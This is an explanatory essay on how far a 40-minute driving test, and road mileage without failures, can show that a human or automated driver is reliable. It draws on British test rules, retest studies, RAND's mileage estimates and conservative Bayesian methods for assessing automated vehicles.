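# What a short supervised test can show about the reliability of a driver, human or automated

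## How a licensing test supports a judgement about later driving

The practical driving test in Great Britain takes about 40 minutes on public roads. An examiner sits beside the candidate, gives directions, records mistakes and announces the result at the end. Under the official rules in *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate who passes may start driving alone straight away, and most go on to drive for decades without another test. Licensing therefore relies on a short observed drive to judge years of driving that nobody observes. Developers of self-driving cars want permission to put vehicles on the road with no one at the wheel, and an obvious suggestion is to give the machine a driving test too. How much its pass would show depends on why a person's pass is evidence of how they will drive later.

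### The British test

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), the government body that runs the test, lists its five parts in a guide for candidates, *What happens during the test*: an eyesight check, two questions about vehicle safety, general driving, a reversing exercise, and about 20 minutes of "independent driving", following a satnav or road signs instead of the examiner's directions. The law requires at least 30 minutes of driving. A chapter of DVSA's guidance for examiners, *1. Car driving test*, gives the total as 38 to 40 minutes.

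A local manager lays out and approves a set of routes for each test centre, and the examiner chooses one and should keep to it. The rules on routes, in *6. General technical matters*, call for some urban driving and as much driving as practicable on faster roads, including rural ones. They exclude motorways, although a new licence holder may drive on one the same day. The listed test requirements do not include driving in darkness, in rain or on ice.

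Examiners classify mistakes by how dangerous they are. *11. Guide to assessment and marking* gives the example of a candidate pulling out of a junction. If the candidate looks but misjudges the distance of an approaching car and makes it slow down, without compromising safety, that is a driving fault. If the candidate pulls out without looking properly, and so without knowing whether anyone is there, that is a serious fault, meaning a potentially dangerous one. It becomes a dangerous fault when there is actual danger, for instance when the examiner has to step in to avoid a collision. A candidate fails for one serious or dangerous fault, however good the rest of the drive, or for more than 15 driving faults.

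In practice, nearly all failures result from the more serious faults. Baughan and Sexton, in *Driving Tests* (2001), a study from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, reported that fewer than one candidate in 200 failed by accumulating driving faults. Overall, 48 of every 100 tests in June 2026 ended in failure, according to DVSA.

### From one drive to years of driving

Set out in full, the reasoning behind a licence goes like this:

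1. On this route, at this hour, the candidate made no serious or dangerous fault and no more than 15 driving faults.
2. The candidate is therefore competent, and would have done about as well on another route or with another examiner.
3. The candidate will therefore drive safely for years, on roads that the test left out, at night and in bad weather, with no examiner in the car.

Luck can make a candidate's conduct on a test a poor guide to their competence. A candidate who often forgets to look at junctions may happen to remember for 40 minutes, and a good driver may drive unusually badly that day. *Test consistency* is the degree to which a test gives the same result when the same candidate takes it again. If a learner passes on Monday but would fail on Thursday with the same ability, the pass is weak evidence of competence. More than a third of the learners whom Baughan and Sexton studied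 got a different result when they took the test again within days.

Inferring years of safe driving from competence also requires *predictive validity*, which is how well a test result forecasts later performance. A driving test would have it if people who passed with two faults went on to have fewer crashes, over the same sort of driving, than people who passed with fourteen. A test can be perfectly consistent and still lack predictive validity. For example, an eyesight check that every candidate passes every time would be consistent, but it would not predict crashes if they had nothing to do with eyesight.

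DVSA's *1. Car driving test* limits the aim of the test to showing that the candidate is competent and considerate "at the time of the test". It adds that it would be unreasonable to expect a novice to have the skill and road sense of an experienced driver. Examiners therefore pass people who still have much to learn, on the understanding that they will learn it on their own.

The examiner's presence also makes it harder to judge later driving from the test. In law the examiner evaluates the candidate rather than supervising, and intervenes only for public safety. If a candidate asks for help with a reversing exercise, the examiner should explain that the purpose is to prove competence without a supervisor. But a person who knows that someone is marking faults will probably take more care than the same person driving home late from work. Nerves can have the opposite effect, and the guidance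 acknowledges that many candidates are more nervous on the test than with their instructor. A pass may therefore overstate or understate how well somebody drives unobserved, and nobody can tell which from the mark sheet.

Skilled drivers can still drive dangerously. Drivers whom a court has banned for certain dangerous driving offences must take an extended test, with at least 60 minutes of driving, before they get a licence back. *11. Guide to assessment and marking* reminds examiners that most of these candidates have considerable experience and are likely to be much better than learners at using gaps in traffic to leave a junction safely, so they were presumably banned for something other than a lack of skill.

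### Counting failures

A licensing test can support a conclusion about later driving in two ways. The *direct route* treats the test as a statistical sample and uses the rate of failures observed during it to estimate the rate in all later driving.

What this route estimates is *reliability*, the probability that a driver performs without a stated kind of failure over a stated amount of use. Both halves of the definition matter. "She is a reliable driver" has no number attached, whereas "she has a 95% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash for which she is to blame" does. (Psychologists who study tests use the same word for what is called test consistency above, as Baughan and Sexton do, and the two are easily confused.)

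The amount of use is called *exposure*. It is the amount and kind of driving over which one counts failures, usually measured in miles. Two drivers with one crash each are not equally reliable if one has driven 1,000 miles and the other 50,000. The test is a small sample of a new driver's exposure. Baughan and Sexton based one calculation on a 21-year-old man who drives 4,000 miles in his first six months. A 40-minute test at an average of 20 miles an hour covers about 13 miles, so he drives the length of his test about 300 times in those six months.

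Kind matters as much as amount. A driver's *operational profile* is the mix of situations that the driver meets, each with its frequency. Take an invented driver who does 70% of her miles in town by day, 25% on rural roads by day and 5% on rural roads at night. Suppose that she commits 1, 2 and 10 serious faults per 1,000 miles in those three settings. Her overall rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its own rate:

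0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.7 serious faults per 1,000 miles.

If the faults fall at random, her chance of driving 100 miles without one is about 84%. A test held only in town, however long, would put her fault rate at 1 per 1,000 miles and her chance at 90%. It would include none of her night driving, which makes up a twentieth of her miles but accounts for almost a third of her faults.

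*Representativeness* is the degree to which the situations in a test match those met in later use, in kind and in frequency. The town test is unrepresentative in kind because it leaves out rural roads at night. A test that spent half its time on them would include the right kind of situation but far too much of it, and its raw count would make this driver look much worse than she is. An analyst could correct for that by reweighting the results, but would need the operational profile, which nobody records for a learner.

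DVSA changed the driving test on 24 November 2025 with the aim of making it more representative of everyday driving. Examiners now ask for three stops instead of four and for an emergency stop in one test in seven instead of one in three, and the independent driving can last for the whole drive. According to DVSA's *Trialling changes to the driving test*, the stops take place on slower roads, and finding four suitable places had limited how far a candidate could travel and how many fast roads a route could reach. Faster roads matter because 48% of the crashes from 2019 to 2023 that involved car drivers aged 17 to 24 and killed or seriously injured someone took place on rural roads, according to a House of Commons Library figure cited in Fosse 107's *Driving test changes announced with more focus on faster and rural roads*.

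The argument for the change is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. DVSA's *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025) calls the trial, at 20 test centres, a success based on examiners' comments and visits by DVSA staff, and gives no crash figures for the people who passed. Rehearsal also weakens the test. DVSA does not publish its routes, but learners can find third-party apps that offer them for practice, and how a candidate drives on a road they have driven ten times is poor evidence of how they will drive on an unfamiliar one.

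Even a perfectly representative 40-minute drive would almost never include a crash, so the examiner counts faults, which are common enough to observe in that time. A short test therefore relies on the further assumption that people who commit fewer faults in front of an examiner also crash less.

### Checking skills and assuming the rest

An examiner taking the *indirect route* checks a few skills and infers the rest from background knowledge about that kind of candidate, without estimating a rate. Watching a learner handle a dozen junctions and park once doesn't show the examiner how she would respond to a child running after a ball, or to a fallen tree round a bend. The examiner assumes that she would brake for both, because people who can do what she has just done generally would. This assumption relies on facts that the test doesn't check, such as that she can recognise a child and doesn't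 want to be hurt.

The emergency stop is one of several features of the British test that make more sense on this reading. Examiners leave it out of six tests in seven, which would be odd if the aim were to measure how well candidates brake in an emergency. According to *1. Car driving test*, the exercise is included to ensure that instructors keep teaching it, so candidates who never have to perform it in the test should still have practised it.

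The marking also suggests that the test assesses habits. For each fault, examiners must ask whether it would justify failure if the rest of the drive had been perfect. Pulling out without looking once in 40 minutes is a very uncertain basis for estimating how often a candidate does so, but it may be quite informative as a sign that the candidate lacks the habit of looking. Similarly, a candidate who keeps neglecting the mirrors can fail for that habit alone, long before reaching sixteen driving faults.

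*Optimisation of the Practical Driving Test* (Sturzbecher, Bönninger and Rüdel, 2008) similarly classes the German test as a "work sample", a test in which the candidate does a piece of the actual job. This seems to allow a direct inference from the test to later driving. But the examiner also follows what the paper calls an adaptive strategy, which means planning a situation, observing, assessing, checking whether there is enough evidence, and only then deciding. An examiner who doubts a candidate's lane changes may sensibly look for more of them, but the result is then a diagnosis rather than a fair sample from which to calculate a rate.

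Baughan and Sexton go further and argue that the test's main function is to influence how much and how well learners practise before they drive alone, rather than to select drivers. The test keeps few people off the road for good, because most of those who fail practise more and retake it until they pass. Its influence on practice matters more in Britain because the law prescribes no amount of training. (The Department for Transport consulted until 31 March 2026 on a minimum period between the theory and practical tests, and the Welsh Government (2026) lists the responses as under review.) Baughan and Sexton argue that a test could make the roads safer even if its results were pure chance among the people who actually book it, and so revealed nothing about any of them and gave no ground for granting or refusing a licence. It would need to reliably fail people who came much too early, and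 so persuade everyone else to prepare.

If that is right, part of the value of a pass comes from the months of preparation before the test, and the 40-minute test mainly gives learners a reason to prepare. This is a reasonable account of a testing system for people, but it also means that the value of a pass depends on facts about learners that examiners don't record.

### A different kind of candidate

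An *automated driving system* is hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a person watching, at least in some conditions. Its *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its developer designed it to drive in, including the roads, weather and speeds. One system's domain might be the mapped streets of a single city, at up to 45 miles an hour, except in heavy snow, whereas a human licence has few such limits.

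A narrow domain helps the direct route, since a test has fewer kinds of situation to represent. A developer can also install the same software in hundreds of cars and add up their miles, which no learner can do, although the total means less if the software changes along the way. The indirect route looks harder because it needs background knowledge of the candidate, and examiners' knowledge comes from more than a century of human candidates. A machine may have *failure modes*, distinct ways of going wrong, that no learner shares. For example, it might take every junction on the route correctly and then fail to register a lorry lying on its side. Software also does not practise more for fear of failing, so any such pressure would have to act on the company that builds it.

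Whether a short driving test for machines is a sound idea therefore depends on which of the two routes licensing relies on, and on whether that route also works for a machine.

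## Statistical theory: how much faultless driving proves how much

A direct estimate of a driver's crash rate treats a passed driving test as a sample with no crashes. Such a sample still sets an upper limit on how often the driver is likely to crash, but after a drive as short as a test, that limit is far above an ordinary driver's crash rate. Lowering it to that rate takes more than a million miles without a crash.

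### The limit that a clean run sets

Let F be the probability of a failure in any given mile, and R = 1 − F the probability of getting through that mile without one. If the miles are independent of each other and F never changes, the probability of n clean miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A driver who fails often is unlikely to complete a long clean run, so a long clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce so clean a run less than 5% of the time, and call the result 95% confidence. The general formula for the confidence C is:

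C = 1 − Rⁿ

Setting Rⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln R = ln 0.05, or about −3. When F is small, ln R is almost exactly −F, so the upper limit on F is about 3/n. With 95% confidence, then, zero failures in n miles rules out any rate above roughly three failures per n miles.

A crash-free test of 15 miles, slightly longer than a typical British one, gives a limit of 3/15, or 0.2 crashes per mile, which is one every five miles. (The exact formula gives 0.18, since the shortcut is slightly inaccurate for such a short run.) American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the limit is about 100,000 times their rate. Someone who crashed 1,000 times as often as the average American driver would still complete 15 miles without a crash 97 times in 100.

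The same limit applies to anything else the examiner counts. At the same level of confidence, a candidate with no serious faults in 15 miles could still average one every five miles. This guarantee is weak, but it does exclude some real candidates, because about half of British tests end in failure, nearly always for a serious or dangerous fault.

A confidence of 95% means that a driver whose failure rate was at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of driving this far without a failure. The probability that this particular driver's rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

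### How many miles a fleet would need

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to automated vehicles. Its benchmark was the record of US drivers in 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. It calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to answer three questions, each with 95% confidence.

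| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

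The first row again comes from the zero-failure limit, with 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles giving about 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, the best known at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

Measuring a failure rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it, because the precision of the measurement depends on the number of failures observed. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take a fleet 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer fleet would have to drive farther to reach the same number of deaths, so its rate would take longer to measure.

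Later authors often answer the third question with 5 billion miles instead of the table's 11 billion. Both figures appear in the journal article and in the earlier RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. A fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers has a 50% chance of proving it in 5 billion miles and an 80% chance in 11 billion. A fleet that is only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for an 80% chance.

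*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism makes little difference here, because Kalra and Paddock used an exact formula for the first question and the normal approximation only where they expected more than 30 failures. The 5-billion-mile figure implies 43 deaths, and an exact calculation with that number raises the figure by about 3%.

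A more serious problem is that the human benchmark is uncertain and changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many minor crashes are missing from the official figures. Kalra and Paddock assumed the benchmark was known exactly, so their mileage totals are, if anything, too low.

The assumption of 100 vehicles also looks dated, since driverless fleets are now far larger. In a mailing-list exchange about the RAND analysis, the software researcher Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, which has to be decided before 100,000 cars are on the road. He compared this with airliners, where regulators can see that most past types turned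 out to be safe but have to judge whether a new type will be an exception.

### Counting commoner events

Critics of the RAND analysis have questioned the need to wait for data on deaths, the rarest outcome of bad driving. A car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, because both depend on many of the same abilities. If so, a few million miles of crash and injury data already provide some evidence about the risk of death. Critics also note that one crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent events. Counting fatal crashes instead would be more correct, but it would raise the required 275 million miles by less than a tenth.

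Crash and injury rates are worth knowing in themselves, and an unusually high rate of minor crashes gives a regulator good reason to stop a fleet long before anyone dies. But inferring a death rate from a crash rate requires knowing how many crashes there are for each death. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes per death. An automated system that crashed half as often but had one death for every 60 crashes would kill about 45% more people per mile. This could happen if the system handled dense traffic well but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian on a fast road. Injury data would improve the estimate, particularly if they separated severe injuries from slight ones, but only deaths can establish the ratio of crashes to deaths for a new kind of driver.

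### An older problem in aviation

Software engineers had met this difficulty in aviation more than twenty years earlier. The most quoted requirement for critical equipment on civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

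In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and even 10,000 copies tested together would take 114 years. The human benchmark for cars is much less demanding. At 25 miles an hour, the American road death rate is about 270 per billion hours, which is why road testing can at least come close to demonstrating that level of reliability.

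Testing can still take impractically long even if developers repair the faults they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 after six bugs were removed. Even if the trend continued to the target, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

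According to Littlewood and Strigini, faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and finding the rest takes longer and longer testing. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

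Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and what engineers know about similar systems. They deny that the 1993 paper set a fixed numerical limit, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Faster computers, for instance, have since made far more simulated testing practical. As the number of simulated runs grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct.

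As Strigini recalls it, the 1993 argument was also that the limited flying done before an airliner is certified added almost nothing to whatever confidence the engineers could claim before those flights.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

The standard way to combine earlier belief with new evidence is Bayes' rule. In words, a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

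P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. With only two hypotheses, the rule is easier to use with odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

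Suppose that a new automated car is either 100 times safer than American drivers, in deaths per mile, or just as dangerous. An assessor is 90% sure that it is the safer kind, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. The car then drives 69 million miles without a death. The safer car would do this about 99% of the time, and the more dangerous one about 47% of the time. The first probability is 2.1 times the second, so the odds rise to 19 to 1 and the assessor becomes 95% sure.

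Real cars can have many different failure rates, so a full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible rate. Nobody can justify such a detailed prior, and the choice matters a great deal because a record with few or no failures does little to correct a bad one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor instead states only what the earlier evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least confidence after testing.

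Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out this worst prior for automated vehicles. Let ε be the engineering target, θ the assessor's confidence that the car meets it, and p the less strict rate that the assessor wants to establish. After n miles without a failure, the assessor can be sure that the rate is no worse than p with a confidence of at least:

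θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts all of its probability on two failure rates. The probability that the assessor gives to the car meeting the target is placed at exactly ε, the highest rate that meets it, where a good car is least likely to produce a clean record. The remaining probability is placed just above p, where a clean record does least to reduce the assessor's doubt. This is in effect the two-car example above, so that example was already the worst case for an assessor with that degree of confidence.

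The prior makes a large difference to the miles required:

| Confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from their formula. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is close to the requirement for an assessor who starts with 50% confidence. The last row shows the danger in the method, since a developer who persuades an assessor to start with 95% confidence needs no road testing.

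Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence in such an ambitious target might come from a separate safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, if it is independent of the machine-learning software and simple enough to verify by conventional methods. An assessor could also ask how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved to be free of dangerous faults. This is reasonable in principle, but a new technology has few predecessors. Strigini concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how confident one can be before any driving takes place.

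Under the formula for one failure, an assessor with 90% prior confidence who has seen one death would need about 1.6 billion miles in total, instead of 69 million, to reach the same conclusion. The worst prior places the assessor's confidence on a car so safe that even one death would be extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative. The 1.6 billion figure depends on the lowest death rate a car could conceivably have, which the paper sets at one per million billion miles.

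When the candidate is human, the examiner's knowledge of people serves as an informal prior. If that prior is sound, the test can be short because it only has to add a little to what the examiner could already assume.

### Earning exposure in stages

A developer who cannot prove enough before deployment can start with limited operation and use each safe period to justify a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a formal version of this approach, which Bishop and colleagues published in 2022 as "confidence bootstrapping". The assessor calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure, rather than a lifetime failure rate. As the safe miles add up, the bound rises or the period can be extended.

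The size of the steps matters, as an invented case shows. An assessor is 90% sure that a car will never have a certain kind of serious failure, and has no idea how often it would happen otherwise. Before any driving, the worst-case chance of completing even the first mile without that failure is 90%. After 1,000 clean miles, the worst-case chance is about 97% for the next 1,000 miles and over 99% for the next 100. But if the developer goes straight from 1,000 miles to 100 million, it drops back to about 90%, because 1,000 clean miles are too little evidence about such a long distance.

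The worst-case chance of avoiding a crash depends on the ratio of future miles to past ones. If a fleet doubles its mileage at each stage, that chance stays at about 97%, whether the fleet is going from 1,000 miles to 2,000 or from one million to two million. A new British driver may cover about 300 times the length of her test in the next six months. If her examiner had only the same 90% belief and a crash-free test to go on, the worst-case chance of six months without a crash would rise from 90% to 90.2%.

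With staging, a frequent failure will probably appear while the fleet is small, and the developer can then stop. Staging does not make the car itself any safer. In the hypothetical case, there is still up to a 10% chance that the car has the fault, and the people who share the road with the early fleet bear that risk.

### Miles that are not independent

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. If 100 cars each drive 1,000 miles in the same dry week without a failure, the shortcut gives a limit of three failures per 100,000 miles. But if the software fails only on wet roads, the week was closer to a single trial than to 100,000, and the limit is no guide to how often the software will fail.

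Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when an assessor doubts that the software's decisions succeed or fail independently. Their model allows the outcome of each decision to depend on the previous one. With no failures observed, worst-case confidence at first rises as usual, but if the assessor has any doubt about independence, it eventually starts to fall and in the long run goes to zero. A very long clean run could mean either that the software is good or that conditions have stayed easy, and the longer the run, the more weight the second explanation has in the worst case.

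*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also finds that, for automated vehicles, observed failures can allow confidence in a reliability claim to keep growing towards certainty. This looks odd, but a few scattered failures are presumably evidence that the record includes difficult conditions as well as easy ones. A record with some failures can therefore be more informative than a spotless one, though this is not a reason to welcome failures.

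### New software and new roads

Developers change automated vehicles while testing them. Kalra and Paddock add in the journal version that improvements made during a test lasting several years may mean that still more miles are needed. After every update, a strict assessor would restart the count at zero, while a lenient one would count all the old miles in full.

Zhao and colleagues propose a method that falls between the two. The assessor states how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again uses the worst prior consistent with that confidence. The car's 69 million miles without a death were enough for 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the update made nothing worse, that result carries over and the new version needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19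 million miles of its own without a death. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering target, but has only the weaker assurance that the new one is probably no worse than the old. If the engineers have equally good direct evidence about the new version, the assessor should use it.

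At the 80% level, more clean miles on the old version reduce the miles that the new version needs, but only up to a point. After that, they increase the miles needed, because an extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, which makes it easier to believe that the new one is worse.

Developers can update every car at once to correct a fault, which is an advantage over human drivers, who have to learn from their own mistakes. But the update can also introduce a new fault into every car. To be 99% confident that it has not, an assessor would need good evidence about how similar updates usually turn out.

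A change in the operational profile makes earlier evidence count for less, much as a change in software does. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. In their invented figures, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. On those assumptions, 1,000 traffic situations handled without failure in winter provide as much evidence as about 120 in summer.

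Winter driving counts for much less as evidence even when the car moves to easier conditions, and adding more of it helps less and less. If the car were moving from summer to winter, the assessor would have no reason to think the new conditions were at least as safe, so the argument would not apply. A driving licence, however, allows a person who took the test in dry summer weather to drive in snow.

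### Failures recorded without enough detail

Finally, the calculations assume an accurate record of failures. Test fleets often report how frequently a human safety driver takes over, but Zhao and colleagues advise against using a fall in that rate as evidence of safety. Safety drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger and sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the software improves, they may also trust it too much and pay less attention, so take-overs could become rarer partly because the supervision has got worse.

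Even an accurate log can leave out important information. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor inside an automated vehicle that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A coarse log records only that the monitor failed, while a detailed one also records which mistake it made.

The choice of log makes no difference until the first failure, after which the difference can be very large. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a single mistake. To get back to 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions with the detailed log, while about a thousandth of that appears to be enough with the coarse log. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never make one of the two kinds of mistake,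 no number of correct decisions restores the lost confidence with the detailed log.

The coarse log gives a more optimistic answer than the detailed one, even though the assessor uses the worst-case prior with both. An assessor who knows which mistake occurred can consider the possibility that a good monitor would hardly ever make it, which would make the mistake strong evidence that this monitor is bad. With the coarse log, the failure could have been the other kind, which a good monitor might make now and then, so it appears less damning. The worst case is the worst only for the data and model used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with a coarse log calculate the result for every combination of mistakes that could have produced the log, and rely on the lowest.

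## Learner drivers who took the test twice

In November and December 1998, Britain's Transport Research Laboratory retested learners at 20 test centres to measure the consistency of the driving test (Baughan and Simpson, 1999, *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*). More than a third of the learners got a different result the second time.

### 366 candidates and two tests

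Baughan and Sexton report that candidates who had already booked a driving test volunteered to take another within a few days. The candidates received no result or feedback until they had finished both, and the second examiner did not know how the first test had gone. Passing either test earned a pass certificate.

| | Passed second test | Failed second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 | 137 |
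| Failed first test | 75 | 154 | 229 |
| Total | 155 | 211 | 366 |

The two results agreed for 234 candidates, or 64%. Some agreement would occur even if the results were unrelated. With 37% passing the first test and 42% the second, about 16% would pass both by luck and 36% would fail both, so 52% would get the same result twice. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is *kappa*, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

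(0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25

The margin of error with this many candidates is about 0.1 either way. Candidates who passed the first test had a 58% chance of passing the second, compared with 33% for those who failed it. Of the 212 people who earned a certificate, 132 failed the other test.

Learning between the tests cannot explain much of this. Practice, or familiarity with being tested, should mostly turn failures into passes. Slightly more candidates did switch in that direction (75) than in the other (57), but the difference is small enough to be chance. A more serious limitation is that the candidates were volunteers. A free second attempt may have attracted people who doubted that they would pass, and their results would probably be less consistent than those of candidates in general.

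Retests like this are rare. *Licence to drive* (2019), a Swedish thesis, notes that researchers seldom examine the consistency of driving tests, although they routinely do so for large school examinations. Its study of the practical test compared examiners watching the same drive and did not test anyone twice. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) reviewed licensing in American states and other developed countries and found that many current practices lack scientific justification.

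### How much depends on the examiner

Two British examiners who sit in the same car for a check test very largely agree on the result, according to Baughan and Sexton. In the Swedish study, supervising examiners joined 83 colleagues for a day each, and supervisor and colleague reached the same result in 93% of 535 tests. When they disagreed, the explanation they gave most often was that one of them had been watching from the back seat. Sturzbecher, Luniak and Mörl (2016), in *Revision zur optimierten Praktischen Fahrerlaubnisprüfung*, found perfect agreement on pass or fail in three small German studies covering 55 drives.

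If British examiners disagree as often as the Swedish pairs did, having one examiner mark both drives would have reduced the 36% disagreement by at most 7 percentage points.

However, putting two examiners in one car checks only their marking, because both see the same traffic on a route that one of them chose. The Swedish thesis does not establish whether the tests were equally difficult. In *Towards European standards for Testing*, Baughan, Gregersen and colleagues audited 3,150 tests in six countries and found bigger differences between types of test centre than between countries.

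Shumaker (1994), in *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project*, tried to separate the effects of examiner and route. Learners at six Californian offices drove two routes back to back with two examiners in the car, scoring independently. The table gives correlations, where 1 means a perfect match between the two sets of results and 0 means no relationship.

| What differed between the two results | Total scores | Pass or fail |
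|---|---|---|
| Examiner only | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Route only | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.45 |

These examiners disagreed noticeably even about the same drive. The route could also matter a great deal. At the Fullerton office, examiners failed 24% of drives on one route and 54% on the other, although the two routes had almost the same failure rate across all six offices.

The 0.45 for pass or fail is higher than the British figure, which is 0.25 whether calculated as a correlation or a kappa. But the Californian drives took place on the same day, and both examiners had seen the first drive before they marked the second. The analysis also left out drivers disqualified for a dangerous error. Shumaker thought this probably lowered the pass-or-fail figures, since such errors should be the easiest to agree on.

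Other studies suggest a larger role for examiners. In *An Evaluation of California's Commercial Driver License Drive Test* (Clarke, 1995), applicants for commercial licences took the test twice. The correlation between scores was 0.51 when the same examiner tested them on two routes, but only 0.28 when two examiners tested them on the same route. Each figure comes from at most about 65 drivers, so the difference could be due to chance. In *Stryk eller stå*, a Norwegian study by Bjørnskau, two examiners assessed each candidate on a route around the town of Moss. The study found significant differences between examiners, apparently linked mainly to their gender and experience.

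Examiners therefore mark more consistently in some places than in others. In Britain, the check tests make it unlikely that differences in marking explain most of the changed results, but they cannot separate the effect of changes in the candidate's driving from the effect of different routes and traffic.

### A test as a random draw of errors

Baughan and Sexton think much of the inconsistency arises because candidates take the test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. They illustrate this with a simple model in which each candidate has a fixed average number of serious errors per test, m, and the errors occur at random. The number of errors in one test then follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard description of such events. The chance of making none, and so of passing, is e^−m, where e is about 2.718.

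A candidate who averages one serious error per test therefore passes with probability e^−1, or about 0.37. Her chance of passing twice is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%, and her chance of failing twice is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. Her two results match only about 53% of the time, even though her ability has not changed and the examiners make no mistakes.

| Average serious errors per test | Chance of passing | Same result twice, if one error fails | Same result twice, if it takes two errors to fail |
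|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 83% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 52% | 84% |
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 | 14% | 77% | 52% |
| 4 | 2% | 96% | 83% |

The last two columns are Baughan and Sexton's figures. The chance of passing follows from the formula under the one-error rule. Results are consistent for very good candidates, who nearly always pass, and for very bad ones, who nearly always fail. In between, the result is close to a coin toss over a wide range of ability. A candidate who averages 1.5 serious errors per test makes five times as many as one who averages 0.3, yet each has less than a two-thirds chance of getting the same result twice.

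Requiring two serious errors for a failure makes good candidates' results much more consistent, but it shifts the uncertainty to worse drivers. A candidate who averages two serious errors per test would pass about 40% of the time.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a British pass indicated about a driver's ability. If all 366 candidates had been equally good, their two results would have agreed only 52% of the time, so they must have differed in ability. One simple mixture that fits the results gives half the candidates a 64% chance of passing any test and the other half a 16% chance. About 22% would then pass twice and 42% would fail twice, as the candidates did.

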